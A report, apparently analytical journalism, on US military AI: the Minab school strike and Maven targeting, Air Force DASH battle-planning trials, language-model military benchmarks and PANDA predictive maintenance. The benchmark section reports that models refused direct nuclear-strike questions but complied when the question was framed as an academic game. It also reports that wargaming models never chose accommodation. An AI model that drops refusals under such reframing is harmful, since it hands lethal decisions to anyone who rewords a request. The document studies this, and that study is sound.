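In March, officials mostly blamed people rather than AI. Barnes and colleagues reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs caused the mistake, and that officials thought this unlikely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed human analysts. They said the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this site was fixed and already known. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make the error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of software instructed to run such a search, but Maven was already in use and the strike still went ahead.

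By July, blame had shifted to senior officers. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence and that senior officers had bypassed them for "expediency". The Los Angeles Times reported on the unlinked note from 2019 the same month. The public accounts do not establish whether the platform with the alerts was Maven. If it was, its users overrode the software's warnings rather than trusting it too much. The Asser Institute's commentary *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the error was preventable because such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks.

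In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven in the strike. Its account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), relied on people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. If they are right, some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, an example of automation bias. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

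These accounts are more compatible than they seem. All of them trace the strike to a wrong label that existed before Maven used it. The software could have worked as designed, as Palantir says, while people relied too much on the result, as Bloomberg's sources say. The September sources probably knew more than the officials who spoke within three weeks of the strike, but nearly all the evidence from both groups is anonymous.

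The main disagreement is about whether Maven's recommendation changed the outcome. The Iranian navy was a top priority and the building was already in the target data, so officers might well have struck it without Maven. But with fewer targets and more time for each, somebody might have opened the file and looked at a recent picture. Investigators could test this by comparing how often staff checked the underlying intelligence for targets Maven recommended and for targets added in other ways.

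In October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. This settles little, because all of these accounts say that a person approved the strike, and the important facts are what that person saw and had time to question.

### The unreleased inquiry

The US military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, found that staff completed the first two stages within a week and that the results pointed to American responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage.

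A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation, under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. CNN's other sources disagreed and called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. They suggested that the stage may have been skipped because of what happened a year earlier, when a third-stage assessment by DIA undermined President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and DIA's director later lost the job.

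The delay also mattered in practice, because other commanders who were still striking Iran could have used the interviews from the investigation to avoid repeating the mistake. Central Command restricted those interviews to a handful of officers.

The outside general submitted an initial report in April. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cooper also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The official who spoke to Cohen said the later delay arose because the failures went back years and had several layers. By comparison, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021.

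Members of Congress pressed for the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Kaine (2026), a Democrat, sent Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, seven questions, including how analysts can report concerns about a target and why this one stayed on the list after a warning. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also said Congress had not received enough information. By mid-October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

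Without them, the public does not know who approved the target, whether analysts vetted it, or which officers bypassed the alerts. It is also unclear what Maven displayed next to its recommendation, such as the date of the underlying data. The most important missing figure may be the number of other outdated entries on that day's strike list. If investigators found 20 rather than only one, the school was not a rare mistake, and the military was lucky that more of the entries were not schools.

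### The people who kept the no-strike lists

The military also keeps lists of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. A correct entry for the school might have stopped the attack even though the target database was wrong, because someone comparing the list with the database would have seen the conflict.

After several deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress told the Pentagon in 2019 to reduce civilian casualties. The Pentagon later set up teams to help commanders check targets and update the protected lists. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Hegseth cut these teams by 90 per cent and that Central Command had one staff member left doing this work. A PBS broadcast carried by WHYY says Central Command's team was cut by two-thirds. The two reports about Central Command would agree if its team originally had three people.

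Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on the no-strike lists. Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, cites current and former officials who believe the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year.

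It is less certain that the programme would have saved this school. The target entry was already wrong when the teams began work, and it stayed wrong while they were at full strength. Bryant said that people in the Pentagon knew even then that the no-strike list was out of date. Still, the cuts removed people whose job was to look for such errors, before a campaign with more targets than any team could easily check.

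### The law on a mistaken target

Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. Just Security finds that duty hard to reconcile with using data many years old to target a fixed building when ordinary satellite images showed its new purpose. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and Amnesty International conclude that US forces failed to take feasible precautions. According to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*, Cooper called the location an active cruise missile site. That could justify an attack on military parts of the base, but being near them does not make a separate school a lawful target.

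The United States interprets the rules as protecting an attacker who acts in good faith on a reasonable belief, so the protection depends largely on whether it was reasonable to rely on the old label.

A war crime usually requires more than carelessness. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, prosecutors would have to prove that someone intentionally attacked a civilian object. Just Security judged in March that a database error fell well short of this, and that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the building.

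The July reports only partly strengthen the case against the commanders. The commanders allegedly bypassed alerts about the age of the intelligence, but the 2019 note about this building apparently never reached them. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic route to individual accountability. Prosecutors would need to prove that a service member had a duty to keep or check the data, knew or should have known of that duty, and negligently failed to carry it out.

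The UN mission went further in September. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" for concluding that US forces had attacked indiscriminately, which is a war crime. The finding covered the strike on the Minab school, which the mission called "clearly identifiable", and a strike on the city of Lamerd, for which Central Command denies responsibility. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, so the mission did not have to prove what any particular officer knew.

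### Using AI to check the target data

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes software that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies, and helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

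This is a sensible remedy for the original error. A current satellite image and the school's own web pages are independent of the old label, unlike another review of the same entry. A search of such sources would probably have flagged the building.

But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from one strike list and nobody updates the database, the wrong label will still be there when another planner builds a new list. A warning inside Maven could also have the same problem as the analyst's note, which was correct but stored in the wrong place. The military needs a rule that makes a named person responsible for adding every confirmed correction to the official entry.

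Alerts help only if people act on them, and officers reportedly bypassed the ones they already had. More alerts could make this worse. Suppose Maven checks 10,000 planned targets, of which 100 have become civilian sites, and that it flags 95 per cent of those sites but also 5 per cent of the other 9,900 targets, which are still military. It would miss five civilian sites and raise 590 alerts, 95 of them correct and 495 false. With about five in six alerts false, officers may well start to dismiss the correct ones too.

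Checking all 590 at half an hour each would take about 295 hours. Ten analysts could do that in four working days before a war, but not on its first morning. The remedy therefore depends on starting early and having enough analysts, and Central Command went into this war with one person assigned to preventing civilian casualties. It also depends on blocking a flagged target until someone has looked at recent evidence. If a commander can override the block, the system should at least record who did so and why, so that investigators do not have to reconstruct the decision from interviews.

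## Software that proposes battle plans: the Air Force DASH experiments

Maven suggests ways to attack a target, and a user picks one. In 2025 the US Air Force began testing software that drafts more of the plan, in two-week trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third trial, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans workable, compared with 48 per cent of human crews' plans.

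The tools propose courses of action (COAs). A COA is one possible way to carry out a commander's intent, setting out who does what, with which equipment and when. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling or attacks on air defences. Other COAs, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base, involve no attack.

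### From a target to a ranked list

The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions so that developers can write a small program for each, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The 2025 trials covered three of these decisions, which Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The first program recommends what to do about an object, such as striking or jamming it. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out that action. The third adds the supporting forces that the best-ranked options need.

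In an invented example, a commander wants an enemy radar destroyed within 40 minutes, and the sky above it is cloudy. The software first removes every option that breaks a constraint. It then scores the rest with a formula such as

score = 100p − 500r − t

where p is the chance of destroying the radar, r the chance of losing an aircraft, and t the time to impact in minutes.

| Option | p | r | t | Score | Result |
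|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter, infrared-guided bomb | 0.85 | 0.02 | 15 | 60 | Removed: cannot see through cloud |
| Ship's cruise missile | 0.70 | 0 | 30 | 40 | First |
| Fighter, satellite-guided bomb | 0.80 | 0.04 | 25 | 35 | Second |
| Bomber, long-range missile | 0.95 | 0.01 | 55 | 35 | Removed: too late |

If the developers forget the rule about cloud, the infrared-guided bomb comes first by a wide margin. If the formula multiplies r by 200 instead of 500, the satellite-guided bomb outscores the cruise missile 47 to 40. Whoever sets that weight is deciding how much risk to aircrew the commander will accept.

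Each choice of support aircraft or start time multiplies the number of possible plans. Ten ways to strike, with a choice of four jamming aircraft, five tankers and six start times, make 1,200 combinations, most of them nearly identical. A computer can score them all in seconds, but the officer needs to see only a few that differ in important ways.

### Three trials in 2025 and two in 2026

The trials brought software teams together with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft during a fight, at unclassified sites in Las Vegas. Four companies and a military coding team joined the first trial in April 2025. American and Canadian crews ran one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell to about a seventh with the tools.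 The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as the humans. Practice may explain some of the gain in speed, since every crew used the tools second.

In July, six companies and the military team worked on tools for matching weapons to targets. Battle managers tested the tools in 45-minute simulations, choosing from ranked lists that often included reasons. Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate overall as the crews. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and officials estimated that a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent.

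The speed figures for that round vary widely. Robert Claude, a Space Force major general on the team behind the trials, said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The software therefore finished its list about 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 times, based on the time per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. He may have been timing more of the work than Claude was, but he did not explain the figure.

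The third trial, in September 2025, asked for complete COAs and added British operators. The two trials in 2026 linked several tools together.

| Trial | Task | People without the tools | Software, or people using it | Share judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Find possible actions | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on a par with humans |
| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | On a par with humans; one tool about 70% |
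| September 2025 | Generate full COAs | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | Best tool 97%; humans 48% |
| May 2026 | All three, linked | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | No figure |
| July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate COAs | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The May 2026 result comes from one captain's description of a team's work, and the team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and reported only "initial trends", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

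Linking the tools matters because each one builds on the previous one's output. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, only 73 per cent of the final plans will be error-free. Generating COAs is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. Even if each step were right 97 per cent of the time, about a third of plans would contain a fault, unless a later step caught it.

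### "Not completely viable" and 97 per cent

In September 2025 General Claude told reporters that the machine's options in the July trial "weren't necessarily completely viable". Four months later, the Air Force announced the 97 per cent result from the third trial, which had only just begun when General Claude spoke. The third trial set a different task, and the 97 per cent figure is for the best tool only.

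The remark also fits the official results for July. Even if only 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations are valid, it can be as accurate as people who often make mistakes.

It is less clear that the developers had fixed the fault General Claude described. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of the software proposing an infrared-guided weapon for use in cloud. The simulation in the third trial did not fully include weather, so people added it by hand as events such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could therefore score 97 per cent without ever having to check whether a weapon could detect its target in cloud.

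Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (made-up or irrelevant output) in the third trial. This is good news, but a plan can also fail without a hallucination. In the cloud error, the aircraft and the weapon existed, and the plan failed because the software left out a relevant fact.

### How much the comparison supports

The humans scored 48 per cent on work that was unfamiliar to them. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers deliberately took crews outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The crews had about 20 pages to read beforehand, an hour for the problems, and unclassified substitutes for the systems and data they normally use. Many forgot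 or misremembered what they had read, while the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget".

The winning company had also converted the briefing's spreadsheets and text into a form its software could process, and the time of under a minute does not include this preparation. In a real crisis, either somebody would have to prepare new data first, or the software would have to process it in its original form.

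Henley does not define "viable and tactically valid", say how many plans each percentage is based on, or report whether the graders knew which plans came from software. If crews wrote 25 plans and 12 were valid, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 30 to 67 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below 97 per cent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

However, reporting only the best tool's result overstates how well the software performs. Suppose all seven teams' tools were equally good, with 85 per cent of their plans valid on average, and graders examined 30 plans from each. There would be a 29 per cent chance that at least one tool scored 97 per cent or more. A fairer test would choose the best tool in one set of scenarios, then compare it in another set with a crew experienced in that kind of problem.

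Validity is also a low standard, because a plan can obey every rule and still be poor. A tool can raise its score by proposing small variations of the same safe plan. The July 2025 trial measured speed, quantity and quality, and software has a very large advantage over people in speed and quantity.

None of the public accounts describes an opponent who studied the plans and adapted. Suppose aircraft can take a northern or a southern route, and the enemy can defend only one. The northern route succeeds 90 per cent of the time if undefended and the southern one 80 per cent, but either succeeds only 40 per cent of the time if defended. If the north is undefended at first, software that plans against a fixed enemy will choose it every time. Once the enemy notices and defends the north, the success rate falls to 40 per cent. Choosing the route at random, with a four-in-nine chance of going north,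 gives a success rate of about 62 per cent whichever route the enemy defends.

The Air Force seems to recognise this weakness. The July 2026 trial included changing rules of engagement and a focus on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes Ohlund as saying the team is "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios". Henley also describes plans to move tools to classified networks once the trials have validated them. Two-week trials are a good way to learn what software might do and what operators want from it, but they are weak grounds for fielding it. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools in the third trial was ready for operational use.

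### Language models as staff officers and national leaders

The 2025 trials gave the software tidy problems. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test from the data company Scale AI, covers the messier work that comes before COAs, when a staff reads its orders and intelligence and decides what the problem is. It gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. The prompt listed the twelve steps of the analysis and asked for a brief of at most 3,000 words. Another model then graded each brief against requirements written by military planners, 1,257 in all. The grading model's verdicts agreed with those of a panel of planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another.

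The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a judgement. In one scenario, American forces must protect Cuban civilians while separate plans for regime change await approval. A good brief says that commanders must keep the two separate, because confusing them would support the claim that the operation is an invasion. The benchmark classes this point as an inferred judgement, but one of the scenario's documents contains the same warning. Some of these requirements therefore need less inference than the label suggests.

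About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. Like the cloud error, they are hard to spot because every sentence in the brief may be true. The models also made about four of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an uncertain report as fact. The content filter on one model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off every brief in one scenario and four out of five in another, mid-sentence and without a refusal message.

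The 62 per cent is not comparable with the 97 per cent from Las Vegas, because the tasks and grading differ and MA-Bench has no human-written briefs to show what a good staff would score. But real planning includes both preparing the brief and matching weapons to targets, so a tool that excels at the matching may be solving the wrong problem if the brief left something out.

Crisis simulations test decisions further from a staff's daily work. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, Payne prompted each model to assess the situation, predict its opponent's move, and then choose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models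 sometimes reduced the violence.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against the other models when there was no deadline and 75 per cent when there was one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Each model played only 12 of these games, so the exact percentages mean little, but the reversal suggests that a time limit in the prompt can change a model's strategy.

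The framing of a request also affects whether models comply. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine in the study took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

These games are weak evidence of how often a staff tool would recommend escalation. The models played heads of state with no staff to question them, and their options included nuclear war. A tool that matches weapons to approved targets has far fewer choices. Sensitivity to wording is more likely to carry over to tools built on language models. Before relying on such a tool, a staff could give it the same problem with a different deadline or a reworded order and check whether the recommended plan changes for no military reason.

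### The time it takes to check a plan

More options can help a commander who would otherwise overlook a good one. Jacob Mucheberger, a staff sergeant in the July 2025 trial, told DefenseScoop that a crewed reconnaissance aircraft was the obvious choice for investigating something, but a satellite might do it without endangering a crew. Spare plans are also useful when a tanker breaks down or the target moves.

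But somebody has to check them. If an officer needs two minutes per option, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the crews in July took to write three of their own. Checking 300 would take ten hours. The officer can save time by working down the ranked list and stopping after finding enough valid plans. To find k of them, when a share v of the options is valid and each check takes c minutes, takes on average

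time = kc ÷ v

With three plans, two minutes per check and 70 per cent of plans valid, this comes to about nine minutes. That is still a useful saving over the crews' 16 minutes, and it comes from ranking plans well rather than producing many. The saving disappears if each check takes more than about 3.7 minutes, although the crews' own plans would need checking too.

The formula assumes the officer spots every error, but General Claude described the errors in the July round as subtle. If the officer catches only half of them and the software is right 70 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of the plans that pass the check will be faulty. If the software is right 97 per cent of the time, that share falls to about 1.5 per cent. Better software therefore helps a great deal, provided it stays as accurate outside the trial and doesn't make automation bias worse.

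Crews are likely to miss most errors in the areas where they most need the software. Mucheberger admitted lacking the training to fully use other services' equipment. Someone who has never worked with a destroyer's missiles may welcome a plan that uses them and be unable to spot its errors. For such plans, the software could show the key assumptions, such as cloud cover or the missile's range, and send them to a naval officer to confirm. That would take longer than eight seconds, but probably much less than the 19 minutes a crew needed to write a plan.

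## Forecasting aircraft faults: the Air Force's PANDA system

To keep more aircraft working, the US Air Force uses the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), software that forecasts when parts will fail so that mechanics can replace them first. The service's Rapid Sustainment Office developed PANDA with the software company C3 AI and released the first version in 2021. In 2023 the Air Force made it the "system of record" for predictive maintenance, meaning the official source of such forecasts.

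PANDA forecasts faults in two ways, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA*. It analyses records of past failures, a method the Air Force calls enhanced reliability-centred maintenance, and it looks for signs of wear in sensor data. Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness* reported that the sensor work made up about a fifth of the effort.

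### From repair notes to a forecast

To forecast when a fuel pump will fail, analysts need to know how long earlier pumps lasted, but the records are often wrong. Serial numbers are sometimes mistyped, and flying hours may be inflated. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their flight time to meet training requirements, and Navy and Marine Corps maintenance staff shared this concern. If pilots log two hours for every 1.7 they fly, a pump with 500 recorded hours has run for only 425. AviationPros' *How the United States Air Force is Integrating RFID and CBM+* describes one remedy, electronic tags that automatically record each part's location and history.

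The software then has to identify which pumps failed. Mechanics describe their work in free text, such as "replaced pump, low press, ops check good". According to C3 AI's *Improving U.S. Air Force Mission Capability with AI*, PANDA uses language-processing models to infer from these notes what the mechanic did and how long the part had lasted.

Mechanics may remove parts that aren't broken. *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a 'revolution' in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026) describes "swaptronics" on the C-130J transport aircraft. Mechanics who can't find a fault replace the most likely part, then the next most likely, until the problem goes away. If they replace five parts to fix one fault, the log may contain five removals for one broken part. A model that counts all five as failures will underestimate how long the other four parts last.

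From the corrected histories, analysts estimate S(t), the share of pumps that survive for t flying hours. If a pump has already survived t hours, the chance p that it fails in the next h hours is

p = 1 − S(t + h) ÷ S(t)

Engineers often use the Weibull distribution to model when parts that wear out will fail. For example, a hypothetical pump's chance of lasting at least t flight hours might be S(t) = exp(−(t/1,000)³). If the pump is still working after 500 hours, its chance of failing in the next 50 hours is 4 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if it is still working after 900 hours.

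The Air Force also has to choose how high the chance must be before a mechanic acts. If it chooses 10 per cent, the invented pump reaches that level at about 813 hours, which C3 AI would call its useful-life threshold. PANDA keeps a watchlist of parts that need attention, and planners can add work on them to an aircraft's next scheduled maintenance. Supply analysts combine the thresholds with expected flying hours to plan which parts they will need up to five years ahead.

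### What a sensor adds

An age-based forecast is the same for every pump with 813 hours. About 42 per cent of the invented pumps fail before that age, and many of those that reach it would last much longer. For a part that fails at random, age does not help predict failure, because an old part is no more likely to fail in the next 50 hours than a new one.

Sensor data can distinguish between pumps of the same age. According to Air Force Times' *It ain't broke, but still fix it*, the software estimates how far a part has degraded and raises an alert when the estimate passes a limit. Suppose the alert goes off before 80 per cent of pump failures, but also for 5 per cent of pumps that would survive the next 50 hours.

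| Age of pump | Chance of failure from age alone | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 4% | 40% | 0.9% |
| 900 hours | 12% | 69% | 3% |

With a threshold of 10 per cent, a mechanic who knew only the pumps' ages would replace the older one and leave the younger. If the alert goes off only for the younger pump, the mechanic should do the opposite.

Many older aircraft have few sensors, so the Air Force fills the gaps with historical records. Sensor data can also be hard to move and store. The Navy, for example, increased some readings on its ships from once an hour to once a second but had limited bandwidth for sending them ashore. By the end of 2023, PANDA used sensor models on three aircraft types (the B-1B bomber, the C-5 transport and the KC-135 tanker), and only for selected kinds of failure.

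Both methods also need enough past failures to learn from. Todd Downs, an official at Air Mobility Command, told Federal News Network that the age-based method gives a separate picture for each component, position and individual aircraft instead of "a generic average". This helps if a pump on one side of an aircraft runs hotter than the same pump on the other side, but it means each forecast is based on fewer failures. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion about software that decides which parts to send to which base: splitting failures among many depots and bases leaves too little data for AI to learn anything useful. For example, 40 pump failures a year across 20 bases would average two per base.

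### When to replace a part that still works

Suppose replacing the pump early costs A. A failure in service costs B, which includes the repair, the lost mission and any damage. A mechanic who replaces the pump now pays A for certain. Waiting costs B with probability p, or pB on average. Replacing is therefore cheaper when A is less than pB, which means

p > A ÷ B

If A is $20,000 and B is $200,000, the threshold is 10 per cent. Of the pumps that mechanics remove at exactly that threshold, nine in ten would have lasted until the next chance to replace them.

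Replacing pumps well above the threshold gives a better return. If ten pumps each have a 40 per cent chance of failing, replacing them all costs $200,000 and prevents, on average, four failures that would have cost $800,000 in total. On average, though, six of the ten pumps would not have failed.

The threshold also changes with circumstances. If the replacement uses the last spare and so grounds another aircraft at a cost of $100,000, A rises to $120,000 and the threshold to 60 per cent. If a failure could kill the crew, B is so large that even a weak warning justifies replacing the part.

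The rule is exact only if a pump that survives is as good as a new one. For parts that wear out, following it means replacing them too late, because it counts the whole $20,000 as wasted even though the old pump would soon have needed replacing. The table compares three policies for an invented fleet of 400 aircraft, each with one pump and flying 400 hours a year.

| Policy | Pumps used per year | Failures in service per year | Annual cost | Pumps due for replacement on the first day |
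|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for failure | 179 | 179 | $35.8 million | 0 |
| Replace at 813 hours (the 10% rule) | 223 | 93 | $21.1 million | 78 |
| Replace at 380 hours (lowest long-run cost) | 427 | 23 | $12.6 million | 232 |

At 380 hours, a pump has only about a 2 per cent chance of failing in the next 50 hours. The cheapest policy in the long run therefore requires mechanics to remove even more parts that seem good.

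### Why mechanics distrust the forecasts

A mechanic who replaces ten pumps because of forecasts removes mostly working parts, and the failures this prevents never appear in a log. Officials from all four services told GAO that maintenance staff were sometimes reluctant to act on forecasts, partly because they doubted them. Overworked staff also hesitated to spend time on something that was not yet broken.

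Sometimes they were right to doubt. In the Navy's first shipboard trial, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts in a second trial. Because the Navy made both changes at once, it is unclear which mattered more.

Airlines seem to do much better, and one told GAO that more than 95 per cent of its prompts were valid. But an airline may count a prompt as valid if mechanics find wear, even if the part would have lasted for months. The figure may therefore not be the share of parts that would have failed before the next chance to replace them.

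Mechanics may also have reason to fear that saving maintenance hours will lead to staff cuts, because the services use those hours to decide how many mechanics a unit needs. When an Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting tasks such as oil changes, the Army had to exempt it from such cuts.

PANDA also had trouble attracting users. In November 2023, the year it became the system of record, a team of junior Air Force staff reported on how to increase its use. In *ATAC seeks to improve the utilization of PANDA*, Kline quotes team member Daniel Golem: "The tool is great, but we found reasons why it isn't being used". The team recommended a pilot programme, better criteria for choosing parts and simpler measures of success. Telling mechanics in advance that most removed parts will look fine would also help, so that they don't take each one as proof of a bad forecast.

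### Checking a forecast after the part is gone

The Air Force can estimate how many failures the forecasts miss by counting those that came without warning. Finding out how many alarms were false is much harder, because removing a pump at 813 hours hides whether it was about to fail.

Depots already overhaul many removed parts, so technicians could record how worn each one was. For parts whose failure is not dangerous, the Air Force could also leave a random sample of flagged parts in place and count how many fail. Such a trial would cost almost nothing near the threshold, where replacing a part and waiting cost the same on average.

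Early removals can also corrupt the next forecast. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) found that the department had no standard way to mark parts that mechanics removed because of a forecast. If the records list those parts as failures, the invented pump's average life will appear to be 719 hours instead of 893, and every pump that reaches 763 hours will seem to fail within the next 50. A model trained on those records will recommend replacement even earlier, and each retraining could repeat the error.

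The Air Force's software produced monthly reports of how many parts staff had removed because of forecasts, but these counts didn't show how many of the removals were necessary.

### A shortage of tanker parts

The Air Force chose KC-135 tanker components for predictive maintenance because it had plenty of replacements for them. GAO found that three years later the Air Force had run out of those replacements.

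The invented fleet shows how this can happen. On the first day of the 813-hour policy, 78 pumps are already past the limit, which is more than five months' normal demand. After that surge, the fleet still uses about a quarter more pumps each year than before. The 380-hour policy, which is the cheapest, would more than double demand, so the Air Force would have to buy or overhaul many more pumps before adopting it.

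Supply rules added to the problem because units generally have to hand in a broken part before they get a new one, but under predictive maintenance they request the new part while the old one still works. The Air Force and Navy arranged exceptions for their pilot projects, and the Air Force began working with the other services on rules for ordering parts in advance. The Rapid Sustainment Office had no authority to increase stocks of spares itself.

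Demand for tanker parts is unlikely to fall soon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* reports that a later audit linked the tanker fleet's poor readiness to a shortage of parts. Delays to the newer KC-46 have also given the KC-135 more missions and therefore more maintenance. According to Aviation Week, the KC-135 may have to fly until 2050 and possibly until 2075.

### The audits and what remains open

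The Inspector General had planned to check whether predictive maintenance met its cost and availability goals. The auditors dropped that question in 2022 because no weapon system had fully adopted the practice, which they defined as regularly replacing parts based on forecasts outside a test or pilot programme.

GAO's December 2022 audit, the baseline for judging progress since, found little beyond pilot projects and no consistent measurement of results. It left out the F-35, which GAO reviews separately. GAO made 16 recommendations, four for each service, and had closed nine of them as implemented by January 2026.

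| Service | One office in charge | Implementation plan | Measures of results | Regular monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Air Force | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Army | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Marine Corps | Closed | Open | Open | Open |

The Air Force has a plan for predictive maintenance and an office in charge of it, but GAO has not confirmed that it has specific measures of success or a procedure for monitoring results. The Air Force expected to finish the measures by December 2025 and the monitoring procedure by June 2026, but had given GAO no update by January. The Army expected to have its first separately budgeted predictive maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027.

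The Navy is ahead because it measures scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and requires annual reports. These measures don't depend on guessing whether a part that mechanics removed would have failed. If forecasts work, unscheduled hours should fall by at least as much as scheduled hours rise.

### Savings, estimates and promises

Most of the published benefits are estimates by the organisations that run or sell the software.

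| Programme | Reported result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Army UH-60 helicopters | $215 million avoided over six years | Estimate by the Army |
| Navy F/A-18 and related jets | About 80% fewer episodes of pilots impaired by problems such as lack of oxygen | Before-and-after count by the Navy |
| Marine Corps amphibious vehicles | 32% less downtime and 6% more availability after 18 months | Before-and-after figures from the Marine Corps |
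| Air Force C-5 | $1.2 million avoided on eight aircraft in under two years | Estimate by officials |
| Air Force B-1 | $5 million saved on ten aircraft in two years | Estimate by officials |
| PANDA across the Air Force | Up to 25% more availability | Company's view of the potential |

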